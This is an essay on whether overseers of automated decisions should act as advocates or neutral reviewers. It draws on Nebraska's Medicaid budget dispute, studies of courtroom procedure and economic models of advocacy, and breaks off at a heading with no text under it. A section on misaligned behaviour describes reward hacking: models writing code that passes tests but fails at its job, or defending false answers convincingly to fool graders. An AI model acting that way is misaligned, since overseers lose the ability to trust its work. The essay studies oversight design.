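# Should overseers of AI decisions be advocates for affected people or neutral reviewers?

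## What advocates, neutral reviewers and judges each do

An AI decision is an output of an AI or automated system that determines, or largely determines, how an institution treats someone or whether it accepts a piece of work. Examples include the scores from a welfare agency's formula and a language model's grades for another model's code. An overseer checks these decisions, and may be a person, a public body or another AI model. The overseer can act as an advocate for the affected person, the one whose interests the decision changes, and look for anything wrong with the decision, or act as a neutral reviewer and look for evidence on every side. Lawyers have argued over this choice for centuries, and AI researchers have taken it up because models now produce work that people find hard to check unaided.

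### A cut to one care budget

Nicholas Bessey, a Nebraskan with developmental disabilities, relies on home and community services paid for by Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In July 2025 the state's Department of Health and Human Services (DHHS) began to set budgets for such services with a standardised assessment called interRAI. An assessor records answers about a person's health, behaviour and daily abilities, and a formula turns them into a number, the case-mix index, which determines the person's funding tier. According to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*, about a quarter of the roughly 3,400 existing recipients moved up a tier and almost 600 lost funding. Bessey lost 35 per cent of his funding after 14 years at the high level, according to *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, a statement from the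 National Health Law Program, one of the groups backing his lawsuit.

Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026) gives Bessey's side. His yearly budget fell from about $194,000 to $126,437, though the notice from DHHS gave no dollar figure and described his level as unchanged. At a hearing in January 2026, the family pointed to wrong answers in the assessment, including those about his medications, his health conditions and the help he needs with meals. Tony Green, director of the division that runs the programme, upheld the cut. In the passage Legal Aid quotes, Green listed the wrong answers without disputing them, and held that Bessey "did not demonstrate that a change to any of the responses" would affect his funding. Legal Aid also alleges that DHHS never published the rules that turn answers into tiers. If so, the family had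 to show how the errors affected his funding without access to the rules used to set it.

An advocate looks in this file for whatever helps Bessey. She compares the assessor's answers with his medical records and lists the mistakes that lowered his score, but she has no reason to mention any that raised it. She can also base legal arguments on the misleading notice and the unpublished rules. In one petition, Legal Aid asks the court to restore services that DHHS cut using interRAI and to make DHHS keep the increases that other people got from the same tool. A lawyer for disabled Nebraskans can ask for both, but someone with no client who thought the tool unsound would have to doubt the increases too.

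A neutral reviewer would probably start by correcting each disputed answer, running the formula again and reporting the resulting tier, whether it is higher or lower. She would ask whether the old assessment had overstated Bessey's needs, which his own lawyer will not do. She would also check the formula itself. Bamer (2026) reported in *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled* that two parents with professional training told a state committee in September that officials had made typing errors when copying the case-mix table. In the parents' example, one person would receive nearly $68,000 too much and another would lose the same amount. That is also the gap between Bessey's old and new budgets, which suggests that a single typing error could move someone a whole tier. Although the parents are partisans, they also reported the overpayment,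 presumably because it helped to discredit the table.

A judge decides based on what other people have found, and may rule on grounds that have little to do with whether a budget fits a person's needs. The Associated Press (2018) reported that a court in Arkansas stopped a formula that allocated hours of home care to about 8,000 people because the judge found that the state had not given adequate public notice before using it. Someone outside the courts can also act as the judge. Green, the head of the division whose decision was in dispute, decided Bessey's first appeal, although DHHS told Flatwater Free Press that its appeals office works independently of that division.

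### Three tasks and two questions

Reviewing a decision requires finding possible errors, arguing about whether they are errors and whether they matter, and deciding those questions. Advocates, neutral reviewers and judges differ in which of these tasks they do and in whom they serve.

An **advocate** owes loyalty to one party, finds and presents what helps that party, and does not give the verdict. A **neutral reviewer** has no such loyalty, looks for evidence on every side, and often gives the verdict. A **judge** is whoever gives the verdict after hearing others, whether a court, a tribunal, an official or an AI model. A neutral reviewer who works alone still weighs opposing arguments, but does so privately, so nobody else can answer them.

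A good deal of oversight fails at finding problems, though this can look like clerical work. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people in US public defence, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, about software such as facial recognition and DNA analysis programs. Defenders had trouble learning how the software worked. They relied on expert witnesses to spot its flaws, but struggled to find and pay for them. Several described prosecutors and software companies withdrawing the evidence once a judge had given the defence a chance to examine the tool rigorously. A withdrawal may well help the client, but it leaves the software's reliability unexamined for the next defendant, and an advocate has no duty to pursue the issue after the client's case ends.

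The choice between advocates and neutral reviewers involves two separate questions: whether the person who investigates should take a side, and whether that person should also decide. Familiar institutions tend to settle both at once, so people treat them as one question. A defence lawyer takes a side and does not decide, while a benefits official who reviews a file is supposed to be impartial and does decide. But a court-appointed expert investigates without taking a side and leaves the verdict to the court. And an agency that hears appeals against itself may end up with an interested party both investigating and deciding, which is what Curt Safranek, a father whose appeal in Nebraska failed, meant when he called the process "the fox guarding the henhouse". If a reviewer who both investigates and decides misses an error, she may have needed someone to argue against her, or she may have made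 up her mind before she finished investigating. Replacing her with an advocate and a judge addresses both possibilities at once, so a better result would not show which change produced it.

Partisanship can also enter through the choice of files. In April 2026 Nebraska's legislature passed a bill that requires supervisors to review at once any assessment that lowers someone's tier. Such a supervisor has no client, yet a check that opens only the cuts will never turn up an overpayment. (DHHS says it now reviews every assessment before completing it.)

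Legal rights to challenge a decision often leave both questions open. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) notes that official guidance points to an internal review by the organisation that made the decision but does not specify how to conduct it.

### Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure

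In adversarial procedure, each side gathers evidence, presents its own witnesses, questions the other side's witnesses and attacks the weak points in their case. The judge does no investigating and rules on what she has heard. English and American courts mostly work this way. The procedure depends on each party being able to find evidence. If one party has no lawyer or cannot see the formula, the judge hears only part of the case and generally has no duty to investigate the rest. According to Legal Aid, Bessey's hearing had this defect, because he carried the burden of proof and DHHS held everything he needed to meet it.

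In inquisitorial procedure, the judge or an official investigator gathers the evidence for both sides. The investigating judge who handles serious criminal cases in France, for example, must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. The parties still have lawyers, who can request particular inquiries and dispute the results, but the investigation does not depend on them. An inquisitorial official with Bessey's file could not have stopped because he failed to show that the errors mattered; she would have had to calculate their effect herself. This design depends on one person being able to search equally hard for evidence on both sides.

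AI researchers have built similar arrangements using AI models. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposing positions before a judge who may know less than they do. In *consultancy*, the comparison case for debate, a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. A *critic* is an AI model that examines another model's output and reports on it to a judge.

### Two kinds of misaligned behaviour

An AI system's behaviour is misaligned when it departs from the purpose people gave the system or exceeds the authority they could give it. The definition includes authority because a formula can do exactly what an agency wants and still be unlawful. This broad definition covers two very different kinds of problem.

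One kind of error is a wrong decision about a person, caused for example by a mistyped value in a scoring table or an unlawful rule that a computer applies to thousands of people. The error itself does nothing to avoid detection, and a mistyped value stays in the table until somebody compares the table with the original. Institutions can make such errors hard to see by keeping the rules unpublished or by not understanding them. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people facing cuts under the Arkansas formula, reports that the responsible director and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm. But a court can order an institution to open its files.

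The other is the output that deceives a grader. Developers train many models by scoring their outputs and reinforcing whatever scores well. A model can learn to score well without doing the task well, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It might write code that passes the grader's tests but fails at its actual job, or support a false answer with an explanation that the grader tends to believe. Training reinforces the faults that the grader overlooks, so the faults that remain are the ones this grader is worst at detecting.

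That difference affects how far an overseer can trust her own results. If she can recognise mistakes in welfare decisions, checking a random tenth of them will give her a fair estimate of how many are wrong. But if a model has learned to fool graders like her, her estimate of how many of its outputs are wrong will be too low, even if she checks every one. Evidence from courts and benefit appeals mostly concerns wrong decisions about people, so applying it to deceptive outputs requires a further argument.

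### Misses, false alarms and wrong reversals

A **miss** is a wrong decision that oversight leaves standing, either because nobody found the error or because the judge did not believe the person who found it. A **false alarm** is an objection to a decision that was right. A **wrong reversal** occurs when the judge believes a false alarm and overturns the right decision.

All three terms apply to the decision as a whole, which can be right even when some of the details behind it are wrong. Safranek listed 49 issues and errors in his son's assessment, and DHHS changed several answers, but his son's index stayed at 1.23, 0.01 short of the high tier. If the tier was right all along, Safranek's appeal was a false alarm, even though some of his corrections were true. If the tier was wrong, the appeal ended in a miss.

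Appeal statistics alone cannot distinguish between those possibilities. Flatwater Free Press found that DHHS had closed 107 appeals by the end of January 2026 without reversing a decision. DHHS upheld 61 decisions, and the other 46 appeals were withdrawn or dismissed. Nebraska Public Media's *Developmental disability advocates seek fresh takes on policy* (2026) reported on 1 May that there had been 230 appeals, still with no successes. The record would look the same whether the tool made no mistakes or the reviewer missed them all. It also omits corrections made without a verdict. DHHS says it adjusted the assessment before the hearing in some of the withdrawn and dismissed appeals. A later Arkansas lawsuit over in-home care also ended without a verdict, in a settlement that included $460,000 and a promise of changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000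 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

The number of errors an overseer catches means little without a count of its false alarms. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. An indiscriminate overseer objects to all 1,000, so it catches all 100 errors but also raises 900 false alarms. A selective overseer objects to 120 decisions, 80 of them wrong, so it misses 20 errors and raises 40 false alarms. Both report to a judge who accepts nine in ten sound objections and one in ten false alarms.

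With the indiscriminate overseer, the judge hears 1,000 objections, corrects 90 wrong decisions and overturns 90 right ones. Ten of the original errors remain, so 100 decisions are wrong at the end, the same number as before the review. With the selective overseer, the judge corrects 72 wrong decisions and overturns 4 right ones. That leaves 28 of the original errors and 32 wrong decisions in all.

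The comparison can still flip if one mistake is worse than the other. A miss may take away care that somebody needs, while a wrong reversal may only cost the state money. If a wrong reversal does *w* times the harm of a miss, the overseer who objects to everything does better when 10 + 90*w* is less than 28 + 4*w*, which happens when *w* is below about 0.21. So a person who thinks a miss is five times as bad as a wrong reversal should, on these numbers, narrowly prefer that overseer. The assumption most likely to fail is that the judge keeps listening to her, because in practice the judge would soon stop.

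### Hard cases

A doctor who appeals an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment is an advocate, even if she doesn't think of herself as one. She selects the parts of the patient's record that support the treatment and presents them to the insurer, which makes the decision. Like a lawyer, she has a duty to be honest that limits what she may write, but she is still on the patient's side. If she is also paid for providing the treatment, she has a financial interest that can conflict with the patient's interests.

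An auditor paid by the company she audits has the tasks and formal duties of a neutral reviewer, but the fee gives her a reason to neglect them. Nebraska offers a close parallel. Nebraska DHHS's *DHHS Partners with Independent Third Party to Evaluate interRAI Implementation* (2026), dated 18 August, announced a $420,000 contract, exempt from competitive bidding, with the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, which was to deliver its findings to DHHS. Thirteen days later, after families and advocates raised concerns, Nebraska DHHS's *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation* (2026) promised open bidding. Bidding may lead to a better firm, but DHHS will still write the criteria and choose the winner. A reviewer in this position has a duty to be neutral but depends on the organization she reviews, so it takes evidence about her conduct to tell whether she fulfills that duty.

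A union representative who defends a worker against an automated productivity score is an advocate, but she also represents the other members. She may drop a weak complaint to keep her credibility with management for stronger ones, which serves the members as a group but hurts the worker who complained. Lawyers for the poor face a similar conflict. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Advocates in Arkansas at odds over Medicaid suit* describes a temporary order that reversed Medicaid cuts for seven of Legal Aid's clients but not for thousands of others. Legal Aid then opposed another disability group's request to join the case.

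A critic is a model that a developer tells to find flaws in another model's output. It is partisan against the output, but it is closer to a prosecutor than to an advocate for the affected person, because it will report a flaw whether the correction would help or hurt that person. For a model, "loyalty" means both what its instructions ask for and what its training rewarded, and the two can conflict. If training rewarded a critic for every flaw the judge accepted, an instruction to be fair may not make it a neutral reviewer.

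Job titles don't reliably show what people do, either. An ombudsman is usually an independent official who investigates complaints against an institution and recommends a remedy without taking the complainant's side. But in Nebraska DHHS's *State Long-Term Care Ombudsman Program Federal Fiscal Year 2025 Report* (2026), Green, the director who upheld Bessey's cut, describes the state's ombudsman as an "independent advocate" for people in long-term care.

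## Can one reviewer look for both sides of a case?

The best-known argument that one person cannot look for both sides of a case well comes from Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher, and John Randall, a practising lawyer. They made it in a 1958 report for the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools, which explained why courts need partisan lawyers. Freedman (1998) quotes the central passage in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*. Fuller and Randall argued that someone hearing a case soon sees a familiar pattern in it and labels the case before all the evidence is in. This can happen even if she is neither lazy nor prejudiced, because she needs a tentative theory to tell which testimony is relevant. But evidence that fits the theory then "makes a strong imprint on the mind", and she pays less attention to whatever contradicts it. Fuller thought the only effective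 remedy was to have opposing advocates present the case.

The argument has four premises:

1. Someone who must decide a case forms a theory of it early.
2. The theory narrows what she looks for and colours what she finds.
3. Someone bound to one side keeps looking after she would have stopped.
4. The judge decides better for hearing what that person found.

The risk that a reviewer will form a theory of the case early would justify having different people investigate and judge it, but both could still be neutral. The argument for advocates therefore depends on showing that partisans find or present something a neutral investigator would not.

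### Early theories

People do lean towards one side early, even when warned not to. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes an experiment in which Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo gave college students background facts, opening arguments and witness affidavits from a mock case. 126 students read a civil case and another 122 read a criminal one. They first watched a video, made for Wisconsin jurors, that told them not to reach hasty conclusions. As they read, they marked which party each item favoured and which verdict they were leaning towards. Newswise reports that 75 per cent of the students distorted some of the evidence to favour the verdict then in the lead, and that a second experiment, with 148 prospective jurors from a Wisconsin courthouse, also supported the hypothesis that people do this.

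This is good evidence for Fuller's view of how people judge, but it raises some doubt about his remedy, because the readers distorted the material even though it presented both sides. They might have distorted a single neutral account more, but Carlson and Russo did not test this.

John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind had made that comparison in 1972, using a tavern fight in which the defendant pleaded self-defence. According to Diamond and Zeisel (1977), the researchers first biased half of their student judges by reading them a series of cases in which similar conduct had mostly turned out to be unlawful. Every student then heard fifty short statements of fact, half favouring the defendant and half damaging the defence. In the adversarial version, one person at a table marked "prosecution" read the damaging statements and another at a table marked "defense" read the rest. In the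 other version, one person read all fifty.

In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, Damaska (1975) reports that the format made no significant difference to students without the planted bias, but students with the bias found the defendant guilty more often when they heard a single presenter. The gap was widest partway through, when those students had heard only the damaging statements.

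Damaska's objections to this experiment are hard to answer. The students took every statement as true, so they never had to weigh evidence. The case also had no right answer, and the students who followed their bias may have been correct. A procedure that makes judges slower to convict will produce fewer wrongful convictions, but it may produce more wrongful acquittals, and the experiment could not measure either. Freedman, who defends the adversarial system, concedes that such criticisms "destroy the usefulness of the study".

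Diamond and Zeisel suggest another reading of the result. Listeners may discount what partisans say because they expect it to be slanted, and may be less critical of a presenter who seems balanced. If so, a neutral reviewer's mistakes are more dangerous than an advocate's, because the judge is less likely to question them.

### Starting from someone else's file

None of those students had to find anything themselves, so their behaviour is weak evidence on whether an early theory narrows a search. The evidence on that point comes mostly from people who have worked in or studied European courts. Damaska explains that a judge who questions witnesses herself needs a file on the case beforehand, or she won't know what to ask. The file gives her a tentative theory, which shapes her questions. Boštjan Zupančič, a law professor who had clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana, described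 opening files that held only a police report and the prosecutor's request for an investigation. He wrote, in a passage that Freedman quotes, that "one cannot but be partial" when starting from such a file.

Zupančič's complaint is at least as much about the file as about the reader's mind. A neutral reviewer of Nicholas Bessey's care budget would also start with an assessment the state had carried out and scored. She might do better if she heard from the family before reading the assessment, and that wouldn't require an advocate.

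Scholars disagree about how well neutral investigators search for facts. Freedman cites a study of German civil courts by Benjamin Kaplan, who found the judges' search "neither broad nor vigorous". Damaska guessed that non-adversarial systems put somewhat more information before the court in total, because an official investigator passes on nearly everything she finds, while lawyers are often reluctant to share what they find. Diamond and Zeisel doubted that adversarial and non-adversarial systems differ so sharply. They point out that lawyers for both sides in European courts propose evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished, so the lone official who hears only what she chooses to ask about exists mainly in experiments.

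### How hard each side searches

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested whether partisans search harder for evidence in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. The experiment suits the question about overseers unusually well because the people who searched differed only in their loyalties and never gave the verdict.

The researchers asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case about a stabbing and self-defence. Half were advocates, who believed that their pay depended partly on winning. The other half worked for the court, with instructions to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. Each student had five chances to buy facts with points. Each extra fact took more points than the one before, to imitate the rising effort of a real investigation. The researchers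 fixed whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student found would favour her side. The students then chose which facts to pass to the judge.

When only a quarter of the facts were favourable, advocates bought 26 facts on average and the court's lawyers bought about 20. With balanced or favourable facts, the two groups did not differ significantly. Advocates with strong cases bought fewer than the court's lawyers, about 18 against 23, though that gap could be chance. Across all conditions, the averages were almost the same, 21.7 for advocates and 22.0 for the court's lawyers. Taking a side shifted effort towards the party with the weaker case but did not increase the total.

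That shift changed what the judge received. The table shows the approximate share of facts for and against one party, both among the facts the lawyers found and among those they presented.

| Facts found | Two lawyers for the court | An advocate for this party, a lawyer for the court opposite | Two opposing advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
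| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

The court's lawyers passed on almost exactly the mix of facts they had found. Opposing advocates did so only when the evidence was balanced. Otherwise, the mix they gave the judge was more favourable to the weaker party than the evidence they had found. Most of this difference can be explained by assuming that each advocate handed over only the facts that helped their side. An advocate who had a weak case and faced an opposing advocate bought 27.5 facts, of which about 7 helped her. An advocate with a strong case bought 17, of which about 13 helped. The judge would then get about 7 facts for the weaker party and 13 for the stronger, a split of about 35–65, which is very close to what the researchers recorded.

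Whether the pull helps depends on how representative the first facts were. Lind and colleagues describe it as a correction for sampling error. If a strong case looks weak because of the facts that happened to turn up first, the extra search brings the evidence closer to the truth. But the same search misleads the judge if the case really is weak, and she cannot tell from what she hears which situation she is in.

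The middle column resembles the common proposal to give the affected person an advocate and expect the agency to stay neutral. In that arrangement, the evidence moved 8 to 13 points towards the person with the advocate, whatever her case was like. Lind and colleagues thought this suitable where public policy is meant to give one party a constant advantage, as it may be for criminal defendants. Someone could defend the same advantage for people facing benefit cuts, but they would need grounds other than accuracy.

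Two features of the experiment limit how far its result generalizes. The students chose how many facts to buy but not what kind, so a student who had already made up her mind could not look for confirmation, and the experiment could not show whether an early theory narrows a search. Each student also had only one case. The law students worked hardest when the early evidence was bad, but Diamond and Zeisel point out that an overworked public defender, who has many cases, may instead settle that case and turn to one she can win. Her choice also depends on how she is paid.

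### What the judge gains

How much an advocate's findings improve a judge's decision seems to depend a good deal on whether anyone answers them. Brenner and colleagues, in *One-sided Evidence*, had people predict how juries would vote after reading one side's arguments or both. Those who had read only one side knew they were missing the other, but still leaned towards the side they had read. They were also more confident than people who had read both. So a judge who hears only an advocate is probably worse placed to decide than she realises.

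In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek staged disputes in which one party wanted to hide the decisive fact, and compared how often each procedure uncovered it. When only that party knew the fact, questioning by a neutral judge uncovered it more often. When the opponent had some clue to it, adversarial questioning did better. This makes sense, since a partisan without a clue has to guess what to ask about. Bessey's family knew his medications and how he eats, which gave them a clue about the assessor's wrong answers, but they had no clue about how the formula turned answers into money.

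A judge still has to decide when the decisive facts stay hidden. A companion paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000), found that people deciding under the adversarial procedure had a stronger tendency to split the money equally. An even split can be a sensible hedge when the dispute is over money, but it's a poor answer when one party is right, and it's no use when the question is whether a piece of code works.

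Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) model the same trade-off mathematically in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*. In their model, an adversarial court works from the most favourable evidence each party can produce, while a neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. The parties know more, but the investigator is balanced, and neither method is always better. Textbook statistics illustrates this for a court that simply takes the midpoint between the two extremes. If ten pieces of evidence are drawn at random from an even spread over a fixed range, the extremes mark out that range well, and the midpoint has less than half the variance of the average. If they are drawn from a bell curve, the extremes are mostly flukes, and the midpoint has nearly twice the variance of the average.

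Advocates can also change decisions that never come before a judge. Freedman retells law professor John Mitchell's example of a community where defence lawyers kept pointing out that drug prosecutions relied on one officer's uncorroborated word. After four acquittals, the police began using hidden transmitters and marked money. This is one anecdote, but counting the errors caught in each case would not capture this effect.

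Affected people may want an advocate even if the verdicts are no more accurate. According to Diamond and Zeisel, Thibaut and Walker found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial procedure. Having two lawyers, having a lawyer aligned with the client, and letting the client choose the lawyer each raised participants' satisfaction by about the same amount. Among people who only watched, just the presence of a second lawyer affected satisfaction. Students' preferences may differ from those of benefit claimants, however, and people can be satisfied with a procedure that reaches the wrong result.

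### What taking a side does to judgement

Marvin Frankel, then a federal judge in New York, made the case against advocates in 1975. He argued that advocates aim to win, and that finding the truth is useful to them only when it helps the client. Their methods work equally well on honest and dishonest witnesses. Frankel compared cross-examination to other weapons, "equally lethal for heroes and villains", a phrase Damaska quotes with approval.

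Damaska identifies several other problems that arise even when every lawyer behaves ethically. A witness who rehearses with a lawyer may fill gaps in her memory with what the lawyer seems to want, and later mistake the additions for memories. A passive judge may be unable to ask the one question that would settle her doubts. And a fact that neither side wants to raise never comes up, such as a flaw in software when US prosecutors withdraw the software's results.

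Advocacy also affects what advocates believe. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two standard measures of risk. The researchers led some to think the prosecution had hired them and others to think the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest differences reached 0.85 standard deviations, which would put about four in five prosecution experts above the average defence expert if the scores follow a bell curve. Because the researchers assigned the sides, these differences can't be explained by lawyers picking experts who already agree with them, as they can in real trials.

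Murrie and his co-author Marcus Boccaccini sent the participants their scores, but seeing the results did not make the experts more modest about their own objectivity. Murrie told Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that when asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, people typically named those unlike themselves. A summary in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* suggests that the bias is stronger where the evidence is weak, which is presumably where a court most needs an impartial expert.

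Experiments with investigators and lawyers suggest the same thing. Dan Simon and colleagues asked people to investigate a university disciplinary case on behalf of one side, and their view of the facts shifted towards that side. Spamann (2020), in *Extension*, randomly assigned law students to a side and found that they overestimated its chances within 40 minutes. It did not help to remind them that prediction calls for a more neutral outlook than advocacy. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, concludes that playing an adversarial role skews people's beliefs, judgements and interpretation of evidence.

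These results count most against arrangements in which one side chooses or pays someone whom the judge then treats as impartial, like an auditor who depends on the company she audits. An open advocate does less harm by overrating her case, because she doesn't give the verdict and the judge expects her to be partisan. But she still decides which objections to raise and which settlements to refuse, so she will sincerely raise some false alarms. Neutral people may well form theories too early, but Lind and colleagues' experiment offers encouraging evidence that they report fairly. The students acting as the court's lawyers passed on a nearly undistorted picture of the facts they had bought.

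### Appointed and sincere dissenters

Frankel also observed that people investigate facts in history and medicine without opposing lawyers. Freedman replied that their work suffers as a result, and that it improves when adversaries challenge it. One of his examples is S. L. A. Marshall, a military historian who reported that 75 per cent of infantrymen do not fire their weapons when they meet the enemy. More than four decades later, three historians concluded that Marshall had apparently invented the systematic data behind the figure.

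The reply is good, but the critics in it were not advocates in the lawyer's sense. Nobody had appointed them to attack Marshall, and they presumably believed what they wrote. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) compared groups that contained a sincere dissenter with groups in which the researchers had assigned someone to argue the minority position. Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate did. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that listening to a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more support for the view they already held.

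A lawyer is close to a devil's advocate, because she would have argued the other side if it had hired her. If listeners respond to conviction, being assigned her side makes her somewhat less persuasive. Spamann's results with students suggest that she will soon come to believe much of her case, but this helps only if the judge can tell, and a judge who knows how lawyers get their clients has little reason to be impressed by their sincerity. But Nemeth's listeners were forming their own views in a group, whereas a judge who must rule between two parties already expects each to argue against the other, so I would not assume the effect is the same size in both settings.

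Appointing an advocate has a large advantage over waiting for a volunteer, because most benefit decisions will never attract a volunteer critic. Even Marshall's figure stood for four decades before sceptics discredited the data behind it. An appointed advocate can also point out errors that others can check without trusting her, such as a mistyped value. In disputes about care or benefits, the affected person often sincerely disagrees with the decision already, so her advocate can contribute skill without having to share her conviction.

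### Where the argument holds

Fuller was right that people who have to decide a case start to favor one side early, but hearing both sides doesn't prevent this. His claim that it narrows their search for evidence rests more on courtroom experience than on experiments. Advocates do keep looking when their case seems weak, if they have time. Their extra work improves the verdict if the early evidence was misleading and someone answers them before the judge rules. When these conditions aren't met, a neutral investigator who reports to a separate judge seems at least as good and distorts the evidence less.

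Reward hacking inherently meets one of those conditions, because the first evidence an overseer sees is skewed towards accepting the work. A person or model with a reason to keep looking for faults could correct the skew, as the advocates with weak cases did. But those law students only had to buy the next fact, and they could recognise a helpful one. An overseer checking a model more capable than herself may see a flaw without recognising it.

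## Paying someone to search: the economic case for advocates

The advocates in Lind and colleagues' experiment believed that part of their pay depended on winning, which gave them a reason to keep searching that the court's lawyers lacked. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) builds an economic theory on this kind of incentive. In their model, searching takes effort that the employer cannot see, so the employer has to base pay on something else. That is the only difficulty, since nobody in the model is prejudiced or settles on a view too early.

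### Two causes and an unseen search

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model. A decision maker can move in one direction (A), move in the opposite direction (B) or leave things as they are. In a review of a care budget, A might be an increase and B a cut. There may be a good reason for A and, independently, a good reason for B. If the evidence supports only one of them, the decision maker should choose that one. If it supports both or neither, she should leave things as they are.

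Looking for evidence on one side takes the searcher time and effort worth K, and succeeds with probability x. The searcher can show the evidence she finds but cannot forge it. The decision maker sees this evidence but cannot write an enforceable contract that pays for it, because an outsider could not verify what the searcher produced. The searcher's pay can therefore depend only on the decision, which an outsider can verify, and her pay cannot fall below zero.

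Suppose one neutral investigator has to search both sides. If she finds strong evidence for each, the two finds cancel out and the decision maker changes nothing, just as if she had found nothing. For example, a reviewer of Nicholas Bessey's file might find one wrong answer that lowered his score and another that raised it by the same amount. She would leave his tier unchanged, and someone who saw only that outcome couldn't tell whether she had opened the file. Paying her when nothing changes would therefore also reward a reviewer who did no work. But if she earns a fee only when something changes, her second search can lose her the fee that her first would have earned.

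Dewatripont and Tirole's solution is to hire two people, give each one side to investigate, and pay each only if the decision goes her way. Suppose a search costs $100 and succeeds with probability 0.3. Each advocate wins if she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, so her probability of winning is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A fee of about $476 then brings her $100 on average, which just covers her search. In general, if a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the fee is K/[x(1 − x)], and the two advocates together cost 2K on average.

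The neutral investigator needs more pay. If she searches one side, she has a 30 per cent chance of earning her fee. If she searches both, she earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 42 per cent of the time. The second search therefore adds only 12 percentage points to her chances, because it earns her the fee in the 21 per cent of cases where it alone succeeds but loses her the fee in the 9 per cent where both succeed. The fee has to be about $833 for the second search to be worth $100 of effort. She collects it 42 per cent of the time, so she costs $350 on average.

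The same steps work for any x below 0.5. The second search is worthwhile to the investigator if the fee is at least K/[x(1 − 2x)], which makes her expected pay at least 2K(1 − x)/(1 − 2x). This minimum rises as she gets better at finding evidence, from 2.25K when x is 0.1 to 3.5K at 0.3 and 6K at 0.4. At 0.5, the second search is as likely to lose her the fee as to earn it, so no fee can motivate her to search both sides.

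These figures assume that she commits to both searches in advance. If she sees the first result before starting the second search, she will continue after a success only if leaving things alone pays her more than a change, and after a failure only if a change pays her more. No scale of fees that treats A and B alike can meet both conditions.

### What people did with conflicting tasks

*Conflicting tasks and moral hazard* (Hoppe and Kusterer, 2011) tested the incentive problem in a laboratory, with agents promoting products instead of gathering evidence. Kusterer's dissertation gives the details. The 474 participants, all students in Cologne, played merchants and sales agents. Promoting a product cost an agent €2 and raised its chance of selling by 50 percentage points. In the version where the tasks conflicted, it also lowered the other product's chance by 30 points. For these numbers, Kusterer's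 formulas imply that a merchant would have to pay a purely selfish agent €7.20 on average to promote both products, but could get the same work from two agents for about €4.17 in total.

Single agents with conflicting tasks promoted both products significantly less often than agents in the other versions, as the theory predicts. But merchants with one agent still earned slightly more on average than merchants with two. More single agents than expected did both tasks, mostly after generous offers, and merchants with two agents paid out more in total. The incentive problem seems real, but ordinary reciprocity may have offset much of its cost to merchants. Lind and colleagues' experiment also suggests that the problem may matter less in practice, since the court's lawyers searched as hard on average as the advocates.

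### If the employer can pay for evidence

The cost advantage of advocates depends heavily on tying pay to the decision. If the employer can pay K/x for each piece of evidence, whichever side it helps, each search earns K on average and one neutral investigator will search for both sides for 2K. Whether this is practical depends on the type of error. A third party can confirm that someone mistyped a value in a scoring table. But a searcher paid for each doctor's letter will submit many of them, and it is much harder to certify that a letter is strong evidence.

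*Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the theory, allows pay to depend on the information provided and still concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when they work as opposing advocates. This is probably because someone who already cares about the outcome needs less money to search for information. Bessey's family, for example, went through his assessment without being paid.

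### Searches that take time

Advocates become more expensive when a search has more than one round. Beniers and colleagues let both advocates search for two rounds. If one finds evidence in the first round, the most the other can do is restore the status quo. The employer therefore has to pay her for that outcome too, and she may then collect the money without having searched.

The extra cost can be large. Suppose each cause is sound half the time, and one round of searching uncovers a sound cause six times in ten. The first round succeeds with probability 0.3, and a second round after a failure succeeds with probability about 0.17. By Beniers and colleagues' formulas, each advocate receives 5.8K on average for work that costs her 1.7K. If one advocate finishes before the other starts, each receives only about 2.5K, because the employer can tell the second advocate exactly what she has to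 achieve, but the decision takes longer. Governments often draw up budgets in this order, with spending ministries arguing for money first and the finance ministry then looking for cuts.

### Evidence that advocates can hide

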